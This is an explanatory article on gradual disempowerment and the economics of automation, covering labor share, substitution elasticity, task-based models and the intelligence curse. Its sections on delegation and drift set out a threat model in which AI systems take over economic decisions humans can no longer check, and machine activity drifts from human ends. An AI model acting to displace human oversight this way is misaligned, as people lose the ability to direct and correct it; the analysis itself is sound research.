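# Gradual disempowerment and the economics of automation and growth

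## Labor share, wages and economic influence

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and states as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces people step by step, without a sudden takeover. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose most of their influence over the economy once it no longer needs their work. Economists have studied automation for much longer, with different tools. Many of their models predict a fall in the labor share, the fraction of national income that goes to people for their work, and some predict a fall to nearly zero.

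The literatures on gradual disempowerment and the economics of automation cover much the same event but differ on what it means. If most income comes to flow to the owners of machines, people may simply live on dividends or public payments instead of wages, or they may have lost control of the economy. Choosing between these readings requires tracking a person's pay, labor's share of income and a person's influence separately, since each can change while the others stay the same.

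### Income and spending

Statisticians count a country's output twice, once as spending and once as income. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Summary National Income and Product Accounts* (2019), which sets out the official definitions for the United States, defines gross domestic product (GDP) as the sum of household consumption, private investment (buildings, equipment, software, research, new homes and changes in inventories), government purchases, and exports minus imports. Counted as income, GDP is the sum of employees' compensation, taxes on production less subsidies, the surplus of businesses, and depreciation (the wear and obsolescence of buildings and machines). The two totals are equal in theory but differ a little in practice, because statisticians build them from different data.

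The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Glossary* defines national income as the sum of all incomes earned in production, minus depreciation. The labor share is the part that pays for human work. The capital share is the part that goes to the owners of machines, buildings, software and, in some models, computing power. Published figures for the capital share usually include any extra profit firms make because they face little competition.

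Karabarbounis (2023), in *Perspectives on the Labor Share*, uses a simple economy to show how output can be counted as income or as spending. Firms produce $100 of output, pay workers $60 and have $40 of profit left. They pay $20 of that profit to households as dividends and spend the other $20 on capital goods. Households spend everything they receive. The $100 is therefore $60 of wages and $40 of profits when counted as income, or $80 of consumption and $20 of investment when counted as spending. Labor's share is 60 percent, but households buy 80 percent of the output because they receive dividends as well as wages.

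The size of the US labor share depends on how it is measured. Karabarbounis reports US national income of about $18.3 trillion for 2019, of which $11.4 trillion was compensation of employees and $2.5 trillion was corporate profits. Another $1.6 trillion went to proprietors, who run their own unincorporated businesses and whose income is hard to divide between labor and capital. An Uber driver's earnings, for example, pay partly for the driver's time and partly for the use of a car that could have been rented out. On these figures, compensation alone is 53 percent of GDP. If proprietors' income and production taxes are excluded from the denominator, as in one of the two measures Karabarbounis prefers, the labor share is about 62 percent. That gap is larger than the entire fall in the US labor share since 1929, which he puts at roughly 5 percentage points, so an argument based on a change of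 a few points needs to specify its measure, although a fall to near zero would appear in all of them.

Kulveit and colleagues put US consumer spending at around 70 percent of GDP and treat it as one of the main ways people influence what the economy produces. Consumer spending contributed 1.8 percentage points of the 2.2 percent growth in US GDP in 2025, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Advance Estimate), 4th Quarter and Year 2025* (2026).

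Government purchases cover what the state buys and the services it provides, such as defense, but not social benefits. A public pension therefore counts toward GDP only when the pensioner spends it, as consumption, and the same would be true of a universal basic income. Consumption could in principle stay at 70 percent of GDP in a country where no household earned a wage, and the spending table would not show that wages had disappeared.

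### Rising wages with a falling labor share

Suppose that, after adjusting for prices, output grows from 100 to 1,000 and total wages grow from 60 to 90. If the number of workers stays the same, the average worker earns 50 percent more. But labor's share of output falls from 60 percent to 9 percent, and the income of capital owners rises from 40 to 910.

Total wages equal output times the labor share, so they can rise even as the labor share falls. If the labor share starts at 60 percent and output grows tenfold, workers as a group earn more as long as the share stays above 6 percent. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2020), a survey of economists' models, includes among the possible outcomes a future in which wages are very high in absolute terms but close to zero percent of output. Conversely, if a disaster cut output from 100 to 60 and total wages from 60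 to 45, the labor share would rise from 60 to 75 percent, but workers would be poorer.

A falling labor share is thus weak evidence of hardship. Karabarbounis argues that when better technology causes the fall, aggregate welfare must rise, because firms could have kept their old mix of workers and machines but chose a different one. He adds that households will share the gains unevenly, and that the argument fails if the cause is firms' market power.

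The labor share is also a poor guide to who buys the economy's output. If firms in the economy of 1,000 pay out half of their profits, as they did in the economy of 100, households receive 90 in wages and 455 in dividends. If they spend it all, they buy 545, more than half of output. If firms instead pay out only a tenth and reinvest the rest, households spend 181. That is more than double the 80 they started with, but only 18 percent of output. Firms buy the other 82 percent to produce more goods. Wages and the labor share are the same in both cases, but consumers direct three times as much production in the first.

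### The elasticity of substitution

How far the labor share falls as the number of machines grows depends largely on how well machines can substitute for people, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If firms raise their ratio of machines to workers by half a percent when machines become 1 percent cheaper relative to labor, the elasticity is 0.5; if they raise it by 2 percent, the elasticity is 2. An elasticity of zero means the two inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, and an infinite elasticity means firms use whichever is cheaper.

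When an input becomes more plentiful, its share of income shrinks if the elasticity of substitution is below one and grows if it is above one. This is because an input's income is its price times its quantity. If the input becomes 1 percent more plentiful relative to the other, its relative price must fall by 1 percent divided by the elasticity for buyers to take all of it. At an elasticity of 0.5, the price falls by 2 percent, more than the quantity rose, so the input's share shrinks. At 2, the price falls by only half a percent, so the share grows. Trammell and Korinek illustrate the low case with food, which has poor substitutes. People spent a larger part of their income on food when it was scarce. Factory goods easily replace handmade ones, and people spent a larger part of their income on factory goods as the Industrial Revolution made them plentiful.

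Most of the models in this field use a production function with constant elasticity of substitution (CES), which means that the elasticity stays the same whatever the quantities and prices of the inputs:

Y = [(AK)^ρ + (BL)^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (ε − 1)/ε

Y is output, K is capital, L is labor and ε is the elasticity. A and B stand for technology that makes capital and labor more productive, so AK and BL are the effective amounts of capital and labor. When ε equals one, ρ is zero and the formula is undefined, so the Cobb-Douglas function, Y = (AK)^a (BL)^(1−a), replaces it. If firms compete for workers and machines, each input earns what one more unit of it would add to output. The labor share is then (BL/Y)^ρ and the capital share is (AK/Y)^ρ. In the Cobb-Douglas case, the labor share is 1 − a and the capital share is a.

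To see what the elasticity does, start with output of 100, of which labor receives 60, and multiply effective capital by ten while leaving labor and its technology alone. The formula gives these results:

| Elasticity | Output | Total wages | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 156 | 146 | 94% |
| 1 | 251 | 151 | 60% |
| 2 | 348 | 112 | 32% |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 460 | 60 | 13% |

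When the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is below one, the scarcity of workers limits output. In the top row, output cannot exceed 167 however much machinery is added, and nearly all the income goes to labor. When the elasticity is one, the shares stay constant. When it is above one, capital's share keeps growing as capital accumulates, and labor's share approaches zero. Total wages still rise in the third row because people and machines are imperfect substitutes, so each additional machine makes a worker slightly more valuable. Wages stay flat only if the two are perfect substitutes. The earlier example, in which output rises tenfold and wages rise by half, corresponds to an elasticity of about 5.7 if all the growth comes from capital.

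Karabarbounis calls the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor one of the most controversial parameters in economics. Earlier research mostly found values below one, while some recent work, including a paper he wrote with Neiman, finds values above one. In a later version of their survey, Trammell and Korinek (2023) put today's elasticity at no more than one and treat whether AI will raise it as the central question.

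Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Karabarbounis imagines an industry with two firms, one that uses only workers and one that uses only machines. Neither can substitute one for the other. But if the machines improve and customers see the two products as similar, the machine firm gains customers and the industry's labor share falls, as it would if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor were above one. Estimates of substitution within individual firms would miss this shift. This matters for AI because new companies built around it could displace older ones that never changed their methods.

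The table covers only an economy that gets more or better machines for jobs that machines already do. Automation in the stricter sense gives machines tasks that only people could do before, which the formula represents as a larger weight on capital. Karabarbounis shows that this change lowers the labor share whatever the elasticity is, and notes that it can also lower wages.

### Earning, share, ownership and decision

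Arguments about AI and work often conflate how much people earn, what share of income their earnings make up, what they own, and what they decide. The arithmetic above distinguishes earnings from the labor share. Ownership is also distinct, because workers and owners of capital overlap. Karabarbounis points out that people who work also receive dividends and interest, and that housing is a widely held asset, though the national accounts class almost all of its return as capital income. If every household in a country held an equal stake in every firm, the labor share could fall to 9 percent without making incomes less equal. In practice, capital is distributed much less evenly than wages, which is why economists expect inequality to rise as the labor share falls.

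Shareholders own part of a company's profits, but managers decide how much to pay out and what to do with the rest. Karabarbounis cites his research with Chen and Neiman, which found that companies retained enough earnings for the corporate sector as a whole to fund all its investment. Shareholders can vote or sell their shares, but most never choose any of the company's investments. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms to pass more such choices to AI systems, including whom to hire, which suppliers to use and where to invest, and this could happen without any change in who owns the shares.

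People who own little can still influence the economy through their work. Workers can strike or refuse to join an industry they dislike, and employers have reason to take the threat seriously because they lose output when workers stay away. A household that swapped $50,000 of wages for $50,000 of dividends or public payments could buy the same things as before, but it could no longer exert influence by withholding its work. It would keep its power as a consumer, its vote and any rights that come with its shares. How much influence people would lose through such a swap therefore depends on how much of their influence comes from their money and how much from others needing their work.

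Karabarbounis writes that if technology goes on favoring capital indefinitely, capital may end up producing the entire world's income. The natural policy response, he suggests, may be a national or even global dividend that guarantees everyone a reasonable standard of living. Taxes normally discourage the people who pay them from producing, but they would not discourage machines, so governments could redistribute all income without reducing output. Nobody would need to be poor, even with a labor share of zero. This depends on humans keeping control of what the machines produce, which Karabarbounis states as a hypothesis and Kulveit and colleagues doubt would happen.

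## The economic argument of gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues, writing in January 2025, cover culture and the state as well as the economy, but the economic part of their argument can stand alone. It has six steps:

1. The economy serves people because people do its work and buy its products.
2. AI can replace human thinking in general, which earlier machines could not.
3. The labor share therefore falls toward zero.
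4. Unless governments redistribute income on an unprecedented scale, households lose buying power too.
5. Firms and consumers leave more and more decisions to AI systems.
6. Economic activity drifts toward ends that are not human ones.

The claims about replacing human thought, the falling labor share and lost buying power are ordinary economics, and economists have modeled all of them. The argument also includes two claims that no estimate of the elasticity of substitution would settle. One is that people have influence because others need their work, which is a question about power and history. The other is that delegation leads to drift, which depends on how companies behave once nobody can follow what they do.

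### How people influence production

*Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a version of the argument written for a machine learning conference, distinguishes explicit control from implicit alignment. Explicit control covers deliberate choices, such as voting or deciding what to buy. Implicit alignment is the tendency of the economy and other large systems to serve people's interests simply because those systems cannot run without human participation.

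The paper uses coffee to illustrate how an economy responds to human wants. People like coffee and will pay for it, so farmers grow it, shippers carry it across oceans and cafés open near offices, though no authority ordered any of this. If enough customers switched to tea, the coffee industry would shrink, so consumers have explicit control over it through their spending.

The coffee industry also has to pay pickers, roasters and baristas enough to attract them, and these workers spend their wages on other things that people want. Staff can quit, strike or tell a newspaper what they have seen. These checks exist because coffee companies need staff, not because anyone designed them. A fully automated coffee company would still have to please its customers, but it would have no employees who could object.

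Explicit control depends partly on implicit alignment, because most households get their buying power from wages. Consumer spending figures therefore measure how much people buy while they still earn those wages, and the national accounts don't record the influence people gain because employers need them. Governments that rely on taxes on wages also have a reason to keep their citizens healthy and educated, which connects the economic argument to the political one.

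David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, is one of the paper's six authors. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, he says that Western states have treated their citizens well for the last 200 or 300 years because they needed them, and because freedom and private property were the most effective way to produce growth.

Pensioners are hard to explain on this view, because they do no paid work, yet firms compete for their custom and politicians seek their votes. A defender can fairly answer that pensioners live on savings from past wages and taxes on current wages, in countries that still depend on workers. But if so, we cannot learn much from pensioners about a country where nobody works. States that live on oil revenue are the closest thing to a test, and their record is mixed.

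### From replaced workers to lost buying power

When machines such as tractors and calculators took over work that people had done, people moved to work that the machines could not do, much of which required thought. If AI can do that thinking, it can also do many of the new jobs that the people it replaces would otherwise have taken. People would keep physical jobs for longer, until robots could do them.

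Duvenaud accepts the economists' point that the amount of work is not fixed, and he accepts that, in principle, people would always be employable at some wage. The usual reason is comparative advantage, the principle that even a producer who is better at everything gains by leaving some tasks to others. The economic section of the 2025 paper discusses neither this nor Baumol's cost disease, the tendency of slow-improving activities to take a growing share of spending. In the interview, Duvenaud responds to the comparative advantage argument by saying that hiring people involves trouble as well as wages. He points out that employers would not want 12-year-olds even at a dollar an hour.

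Kulveit and colleagues give four reasons why firms would adopt AI even if many people disliked the result.

The first is competition. A firm that keeps human staff when AI is cheaper and better will lose business to firms that switch to AI. Duvenaud thinks people would be replaced even if everyone was fond of them and wanted to keep them in charge. For example, once machines operated more safely than surgeons, a hospital that still let humans perform surgery would look reckless.

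AI is also easier to scale than a human workforce. A hospital that needs another hundred radiologists has to wait for people to train, whereas one that uses AI can run more copies as soon as it has the computing power. Rules on liability, employment and tax take years to change, so firms may rebuild their operations around AI before governments respond, leaving gaps in governance when rules would matter most.

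The remaining incentive, anticipatory disinvestment, can weaken people's position in the labor market before AI can match their work, because people stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace. Suppose a student expects AI to read medical scans within ten years. Training as a radiologist takes about that long, so she chooses something else. If enough students do the same, hospitals run short of radiologists and have to buy AI systems, perhaps including systems that are worse than those students would have been. Duvenaud expects investors to reason the same way about universities and to question funding human skills that will earn less than machines.

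Kulveit and colleagues rely on economists' work for the effect on wages instead of building their own model. That work includes simulations by Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which wages can collapse once machines can do every task. The claim about the labor share does not require wages to collapse. In the earlier example with perfect substitutes, total wages stay at 60 however much capital is added, so a hundredfold rise in effective capital would raise output from 100 to 4,060 and reduce labor's share to 1.5 percent.

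Buying power falls with the labor share only if most people own little capital and governments do not make up the difference. The tax needed to make it up depends on the goal. In the economy with an output of 4,060, a tax of 1.5 percent of output would raise as much as workers earn in wages. Restoring workers' share to 60 percent of output would take a tax of about 58 percent of output. The paper's description of the redistribution as unprecedented therefore fits the aim of preserving people's share of the economy far better than the aim of keeping them fed, at least once output has grown that much. Early in the transition, the two aims would cost nearly the same. To replace employees' compensation before output had grown, the US government would have to transfer more than half of GDP every year.

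### Delegation and drift

People already delegate most economic decisions, as shareholders do to managers, so delegating them to AI is not in itself a loss of control. If an AI shopping assistant reliably buys the groceries a family likes, the family's tastes still determine what the shop stocks.

Control weakens when people can no longer check what their delegates do, or when checking takes too much time or money. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Duvenaud for 80,000 Hours, describes offices where AI systems work so fast that a human would slow them down and introduce errors for them to correct. A company that insisted on human approval would fall behind its rivals. Its managers could keep their titles and legal authority while approving decisions they did not understand.

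In the last step of the paper's argument, Duvenaud expects something like growth for growth's sake to take the place of human wants. This does not require AI systems to have secret plans. Suppose two automated companies each start with $100 million and earn 20 percent a year. The first reinvests everything. The second pays half its earnings to its owners, who spend the money on things they enjoy, so it grows by only 10 percent a year. After 30 years, the first company is worth about $23.7 billion and the second about $1.7 billion. More than nine-tenths of the activity then takes place in the company that gives people nothing to consume, although nobody set out to build such an economy.

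An economist would ask who owns the first company. If its owners can demand a dividend whenever they like, they have simply saved a great deal, and their wealth will serve human ends when they spend it. Many growth models build this in by assuming that households own the machines and invest only to consume later. The company is an example of drift only if its owners can no longer demand dividends, or never do. The paper's claim about drift therefore depends heavily on its claim about delegation.

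Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI to amplify the economy's existing faults by pursuing the same goals more powerfully. Duvenaud's example is clickbait. Viewers regret the time they spend on it, and creators know they are making it, but a creator who switches to long educational videos loses viewers. Giving every creator an obedient AI assistant would not change that incentive. Still, clickbait is a minor failure in an economy that mostly sells people things they want. The example makes the mechanism believable but does not show how large the effect would be.

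Duvenaud says the biggest reason for hope is that if everyone had a trustworthy AI adviser, people could foresee gradual disempowerment and organize against it. But he worries that people can all foresee a disaster, as with some wars, and still fail to coordinate to prevent it. He also worries that governments may not let citizens have AI systems that are good at organizing opposition. Both concerns are reasonable, but neither is a reason to expect failure in every case.

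### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Relative disempowerment means that people lose their share of economic influence while staying well off. They may even become richer. In the earlier example, where firms reinvest nine-tenths of their profits, households buy more than twice as much as before but a far smaller share of output. Companies and the AI systems that run them would direct the rest, and would decide which industries expand and what scientists work on.

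Duvenaud thinks this stage could be long and pleasant. Services would become cheap and good, people would live in what he calls luxury apartments, and the machine economy would grow in the background with little to bring it into conflict with them.

Absolute disempowerment means that people can no longer meet their basic needs. The main mechanism is competition for things that people need and machines can also use, above all land and energy. Their prices could rise even as most others fell. For example, a family that earns $60,000 might spend $20,000 of it on housing, food and power. Its income could double to $120,000 while companies that want the same land and electricity for data centers and factories push the cost of those necessities up sevenfold, to $140,000. The family could not afford them even if everything else were free.

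This is a standard story about relative prices, and it has an obvious exception. A family that owned its land would grow richer as companies bid for it. Duvenaud answers by pointing to property taxes, which some people already favor because they push older owners out of houses larger than they need. If the tax follows the land's market value, the family must pay in proportion to what the land could earn if it were used for machines. He imagines a government, or the wider economy, coming to regard an acre that supports a handful of people as "criminally decadent" when the same resources could run millions of virtual beings.

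Wiblin objects that Earth is a tiny part of the resources available in space, so an expanding machine civilization would lose almost nothing by setting aside half the planet's surface for people forever. He asks why it would not agree to do so. Duvenaud replies that there may be no one able to make such an agreement. He compares people to a monkey in a jungle beside a growing city. A single government could decide to protect the jungle. Without one, whoever lives next to the last few trees has a good reason to clear them, even if the land matters little to the city as a whole.

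The reply works only if no government or treaty protects people's land. Duvenaud does not claim to have ruled that out, and says he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people could not go on collecting some small rent forever. In an economy thousands of times larger than today's, a small rent would be plenty to live on. The case for relative disempowerment is therefore stronger than the case for absolute disempowerment, because the latter also requires scarcity and a failure of property rights or public support. Kulveit and colleagues still class an irreversible loss of influence as an existential catastrophe, so their conclusion does not depend on people going hungry.

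### The intelligence curse

A related argument starts from the motives of the powerful. In an essay on capital and ambition after AGI, Rudolf Laine argued that when AI replaces labor, society has less incentive to care about people, while those who already hold power become more effective and harder to dislodge. Shortly afterward, Drago set out to name this problem in *The Intelligence Curse*.

Today a rich person with an ambitious project has to find talented people and persuade them to join, and some of them would rather start a rival company. Work therefore gives people who start without wealth or influence a way to gain both. Once money can buy any number of copies of the best AI worker, the rich no longer need to persuade anyone, which could entrench their position. The Intelligence Curse, an essay series Drago and Laine later wrote together, warns that present power structures could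 become permanent.

The Intelligence Curse argues, in the chapter that defines the term, that states and large companies care about ordinary people for two reasons. People bring in money, through taxes or profits, and they can threaten those in power, through votes or revolt. Governments build schools partly because educated workers pay more tax. Technology companies offer free meals and laundry because they compete for engineers. If AI brings in the money instead, spending on people no longer earns a return.

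Drago and Laine compare this with the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with more varied economies. A government that gets its revenue from an oil field has little financial reason to educate anyone except the people who run the field. They argue that AI could weaken this reason further, because it does not run out and could eventually replace even the people who manage and guard it.

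They apply the same reasoning to the hope that people will always prefer human teachers. Parents may well prefer them, but a government that no longer profits from educated citizens has less reason to pay for schools, and parents without incomes cannot pay either. The powerful would not need ordinary people as customers either. States want territory and rich individuals may want to colonize Mars, and demand from such projects could sustain the economy.

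Oil states have fared very differently from one another. Drago and Laine quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 a person between 1995 and 2014, and each had the same autocratic ruler from the 1970s. Deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers in such countries spend more on public welfare when they fear revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would still protect the public if rulers had AI surveillance and cheap armed drones.

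Norway is a happier example. Its oil fund holds more than $300,000 for each citizen, and Drago and Laine credit the strong democracy and capable civil service that Norway had before it found oil. This suggests that where good institutions already exist, a government may not neglect its people even when it has an incentive to. But Norway is an imperfect test, because oil supplies only about 30 percent of state revenue, so the government still needs working citizens. A government funded almost entirely by AI companies would not. Drago and Laine propose watching for a shift toward the revenue mix of an oil state, which would be a sign that the resource curse had taken hold. In 2022, corporate taxes averaged 11.5 percent of revenue across the OECD's mostly rich member countries.

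Both arguments hold that people are safer while others need their work, but they disagree about who ends up in control. Drago and Laine expect the powerful actors to remain under human control, at least for a while, and to take most of the gains. In their account, most people lose, and by default many become poor, because those who control the powerful actors get what they want. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the winners may lose control as well. A chief executive who must accept the AI's advice or go bankrupt has little more say over the company's direction than the staff it dismissed. Strong democracy and widely shared ownership would do much to counter the intelligence curse, but they would stop gradual disempowerment only if voters and shareholders could still direct the systems that acted for them.

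## Task-based models of automation

In the production functions used so far, automation appears only as a larger weight on capital. Task-based models account for that weight by treating output as the result of many tasks, each done by a person or a machine. In these models, the disempowerment argument's claim that the labor share falls toward zero is a claim about how many tasks people will still do.

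### From Zeira to Acemoglu and Restrepo

*Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth* (Zeira, 1998) studies inventions that let firms produce with less labor but more capital. These inventions are worth buying only where labor is expensive. A machine that costs $20,000 a year to run will replace a worker who earns $40,000 but not one who earns $5,000. Firms therefore adopt these inventions only in countries with high productivity, which widens the productivity gap between those countries and the rest.

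Wages rise in this model even as machines take over tasks, because people in the remaining tasks work with more capital and each adds more to output. Higher wages then make more machines worth buying. But Nakamura and Zeira (2018), in *Automation and Unemployment*, acknowledge that the 1998 model contradicts the historical record in two ways. It implies that labor's share of output goes to zero in the long run, and that all growth comes from adding capital and labor, with none from general improvements in productivity. They fix both problems by adding a steady supply of new tasks for people.

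New tasks alone do not guarantee that labor keeps a share of income. Nakamura and Zeira also assume that labor's share never falls below some positive floor. They describe this as an assumption about the future and defend it by pointing to a long record of labor shares around two-thirds. They further assume that firms adopt every new task and every new machine, and from these assumptions they prove that unemployment caused by automation shrinks toward zero. The proof is not evidence against gradual disempowerment, because Kulveit and colleagues reject the assumption that labor's share stays above a floor.

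Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo gave the framework its current form. In *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018), new tasks replace the oldest ones, and people have their greatest advantage over machines in the newest tasks. If automation outpaces the creation of new tasks, labor becomes cheap relative to capital, and inventing new tasks for people becomes more profitable relative to automating existing ones. Under some conditions, this keeps the labor share stable. This mechanism depends on people being better than machines at new tasks when those tasks first appear. An AI that could learn a new task as quickly as a person would remove that advantage.

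### Task assignment and its three effects

Firms assign each task by comparing costs. If a worker earns w an hour and completes γ_L units of the task in that time, a unit costs w/γ_L. If a machine rents for r an hour and completes γ_K units, a unit costs r/γ_K. The firm uses the machine when

r/γ_K < w/γ_L

A machine can replace a person at a task even if it is less productive, as long as it costs less per unit of output. A person who earns $30 an hour and reads ten medical scans in that time costs $3 a scan, while a machine that rents for $8 an hour and reads four costs $2.

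Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Automation and New Tasks* (2019) separates three effects of technology on the demand for labor. They are easiest to see in the identity used earlier, where the average wage equals the labor share times output per worker. The displacement effect lowers the labor share, because machines earn the income from tasks that people used to do. The productivity effect raises output, because firms automate to cut costs, and cheaper production increases demand for the remaining human tasks. The reinstatement effect raises the labor share again when new tasks for people appear.

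Wages can fall when a machine is only slightly cheaper than the person it replaces. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such technologies "so-so". They displace as many people as a highly productive machine would, but add little to output.

### An economy with ten tasks

Suppose that ten tasks contribute equally to output in Cobb-Douglas form, so each task always earns a tenth of all income. Six units of labor do six of the tasks and four units of capital do the other four, and every unit is equally productive. If output is 100, labor receives 60 and capital receives 40, or 10 per unit of each.

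Now a machine becomes able to do one more task. The people who did it move to the other five human tasks, which then have 1.2 units of labor each. The four units of capital have to cover five tasks, at 0.8 units each. If the machine is 1.5 times as productive as a person at the new task, output becomes

100 × 1.2^0.5 × 0.8^0.5 × 1.5^0.1 ≈ 102

Labor's share of income drops from 60 to 50 percent, which by itself would cut wages by about 17 percent. Output rises by only 2 percent, so wages end up about 15 percent lower. A machine ten times as productive as a person would raise output by 23 percent and wages by about 3 percent. Wages would stay the same if the machine were about 7.6 times as productive as a person.

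| Case | Output | Total wages | Wage per unit of labor | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 100 | 60 | 10.0 | 60% |
| Machine productivity 1.5, fixed capital | 102 | 51 | 8.5 | 50% |
| Machine productivity 10, fixed capital | 123 | 62 | 10.3 | 50% |
| Machine productivity 1.5, capital at a constant price | 130 | 65 | 10.8 | 50% |
| Machine productivity 1.5, fixed capital, one new human task | 104 | 62 | 10.4 | 60% |

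The bottom row adds reinstatement. A new task for people replaces one of the four original machine tasks, so people again do six tasks out of ten. Their share returns to 60 percent and they still benefit from the better machine, so wages end up 4 percent above where they started.

### Why the supply of capital matters

The 15 percent wage cut depends on the number of machines staying the same. With five tasks to cover, capital becomes scarce and its rental price rises from 10 to about 12.8, which gives investors a reason to build more. If they keep building until the price returns to 10, the stock grows from 4 units to about 6.5, and wages end up about 8 percent above their original level.

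The wage rises because automation lowers the cost of production. At the old wage and rental price, the new machine does its task for a third less than a person would. That task made up a tenth of costs, so the total cost of production falls by about 4 percent. Competition drives profits back to zero, so some input must become more expensive. Investors supply capital at a constant price, so it must be labor. Since labor is now half of all costs, the wage has to rise by about 8 percent to absorb the saving. Owners of capital receive 25 of the 30 extra units of output, but only as the normal return on the machines they added.

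Caselli and Manning (2019), in *Robot Arithmetic*, prove a general version of this result. New technology raises the average wage if investment goods, such as machines and buildings, become cheaper relative to consumer goods, as most data suggest they have. In a 2017 discussion paper of the same main title, they also prove that at least one group of workers must gain, even if investment goods become more expensive. If people can move freely between occupations, so that relative wages stay fixed, every group gains. The labor share may still fall, since the stock of capital may grow faster than wages.

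Digitopoly's *an old result on automation and wages* (2019) traces the idea to a 1965 book by Herbert Simon, written before the proof. Simon had wondered what happened to the jobs of horses. When demand for horses fell, their numbers soon fell too, which need not happen with people. He argued that as long as the interest rate stays constant, better technology can only raise real wages. Wages could fall only if the new methods needed so much more capital that interest rates rose sharply.

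The result therefore depends on whether interest rates would stay constant. Caselli and Manning see no clear reason for technology to raise them, because in standard models interest rates depend on growth and on people's patience. But the economist Ben Moll, in a comment on the Digitopoly post, cites his work with Lukasz Rachel and Pascual Restrepo, in which investors supply more capital only at a higher return and the result no longer holds. The ten-task economy contains both extremes, and a real economy would probably go through something like the wage cut before reaching the gain. Caselli and Manning compare only the starting point with the end, so their result does not rule out a long period of lower wages in between.

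Workers collect the gains in these proofs because labor is the only input that nobody can produce more of. Caselli and Manning note that if robots needed some rare mineral, its owners could collect the gains instead. They also accept that labor would stop being a fixed factor if robots became identical to people, a case their comparison does not handle well. In the model in *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026), growth is explosive and long-run wages stagnate when capital accumulates and machines eventually take over every task. The reassuring result in *Robot Arithmetic* thus applies to an economy that still needs people, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that need to disappear.

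More capital does not always raise wages either. Acemoglu (2024) argues that the usual link between capital and wages depends on firms continuing to use the same techniques. Suppose the original ten-task economy gains two units of capital, for a total of six, and machines can do a fifth task exactly as well as people. If firms left that task to people, wages would rise by 18 percent. But machines would then be cheaper than people, so firms would automate the task. Output would rise to 120, wages would stay at 10, and the whole gain would go to capital.

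### When a lower labor share raises wages

In *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026), David Autor of MIT and independent researcher B. N. Kausik ask how far the labor share can fall before wages start to fall too. They weigh the displacement effect of a lower labor share against the productivity effect, and prove that the share at which wages are highest depends only on the ratio of capital to labor. Automation raises wages when the labor share is above that level and lowers them when it is below.

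The ten-task economy shows why the ratio matters. With 40 units of capital instead of 4, automating a fifth task would raise wages by about 3 percent even if the machine were no better than a person, because so much capital was concentrated in only four tasks. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), the source of the Korinek and Suh simulations mentioned earlier, finds the same turning point when the supplies of labor and capital are fixed. Automation at first benefits workers almost exclusively, but total wages peak and then decline as machines take over the remaining tasks.

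The theorem assumes competitive markets and constant returns to scale, so doubling the inputs doubles the output. Autor and Kausik add that the theorem applies only when innovation or capital accumulation lowers the labor share. If firms' market power lowers the labor share, they expect wages to fall with no offsetting gain.

They then estimate that in the United States and eleven other industrialized countries, the labor share is too high for wages to be at their maximum. In the United States, their best-documented case, with data from 1954 to 2019, a 1 percent fall in the share (from 60 to 59.4 percent, for example) goes with a 2.4 percent rise in wages. They attribute about 16 percent of US real wage growth over that period to the falling labor share. In the other countries, the share rose slightly between 1995 and 2021, and they estimate that this held wage growth back by about 6 percent.

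These estimates are much less secure than the theorem. When the elasticity of substitution is one, the formula behind them implies that a 1 percent fall in the labor share changes wages by

(λ × ln k − 1) percent

where λ is the labor share and k is capital per hour of work. With a labor share of 0.6 and $200 of capital per hour, wages rise by 2.2 percent, close to the US estimate. But measuring the same capital in thousands of dollars makes k equal to 0.2, and the formula then gives a fall of 2 percent. The sign changes because the formula holds general productivity constant while the labor share moves, and an assumption of constant productivity in one unit is a different assumption in another. Autor and Kausik convert other currencies into euros to make countries comparable, but that does not establish that euros or dollars are the right units. The theorem gives good reason to think that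 a wage-maximizing labor share exists, but their data do not firmly establish which side of it these countries are on.

### Tasks that depend on one another

In the ten-task economy, firms decide about each task separately, but in much real work the tasks depend on one another. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer modeled production as a chain in which one failed step ruins the product. He named the model after the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), a review of social science research, quotes Autor's 2015 argument that automating some links in such a chain makes the remaining human links more valuable.

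Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, also account for the worker's time. In their model, the qualities of the tasks multiply together, and a worker divides a fixed number of hours among the tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend longer on each of the others and do them better.

For example, suppose a consultant has ten hours to write a five-part report. The quality of each part equals the hours she spends on it, and the quality of the report is the product of the five. If she spends two hours on each part, the report's quality is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32. If software does one part at a quality of only 1, she can spend two and a half hours on each of the other four, and the report's quality rises to about 39. If the software is cheap and firms compete to hire her, most of that gain goes to her.

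The example also shows why Gans and Goldfarb consider it a mistake to judge tasks one at a time. Software with a quality of 1 was good enough for one part of the report, but using it for a second part would leave the person three parts at three and a third hours each, and the total would fall to 37. Automating one task changes the return to automating the next, so firms may adopt machines suddenly and for several tasks at once, even when the machines improve smoothly. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that common indices of "exposure" to AI, which add up the risk to each task in a job, overstate displacement where tasks depend on one another. The income gain lasts only while some essential part of the work still needs the person.

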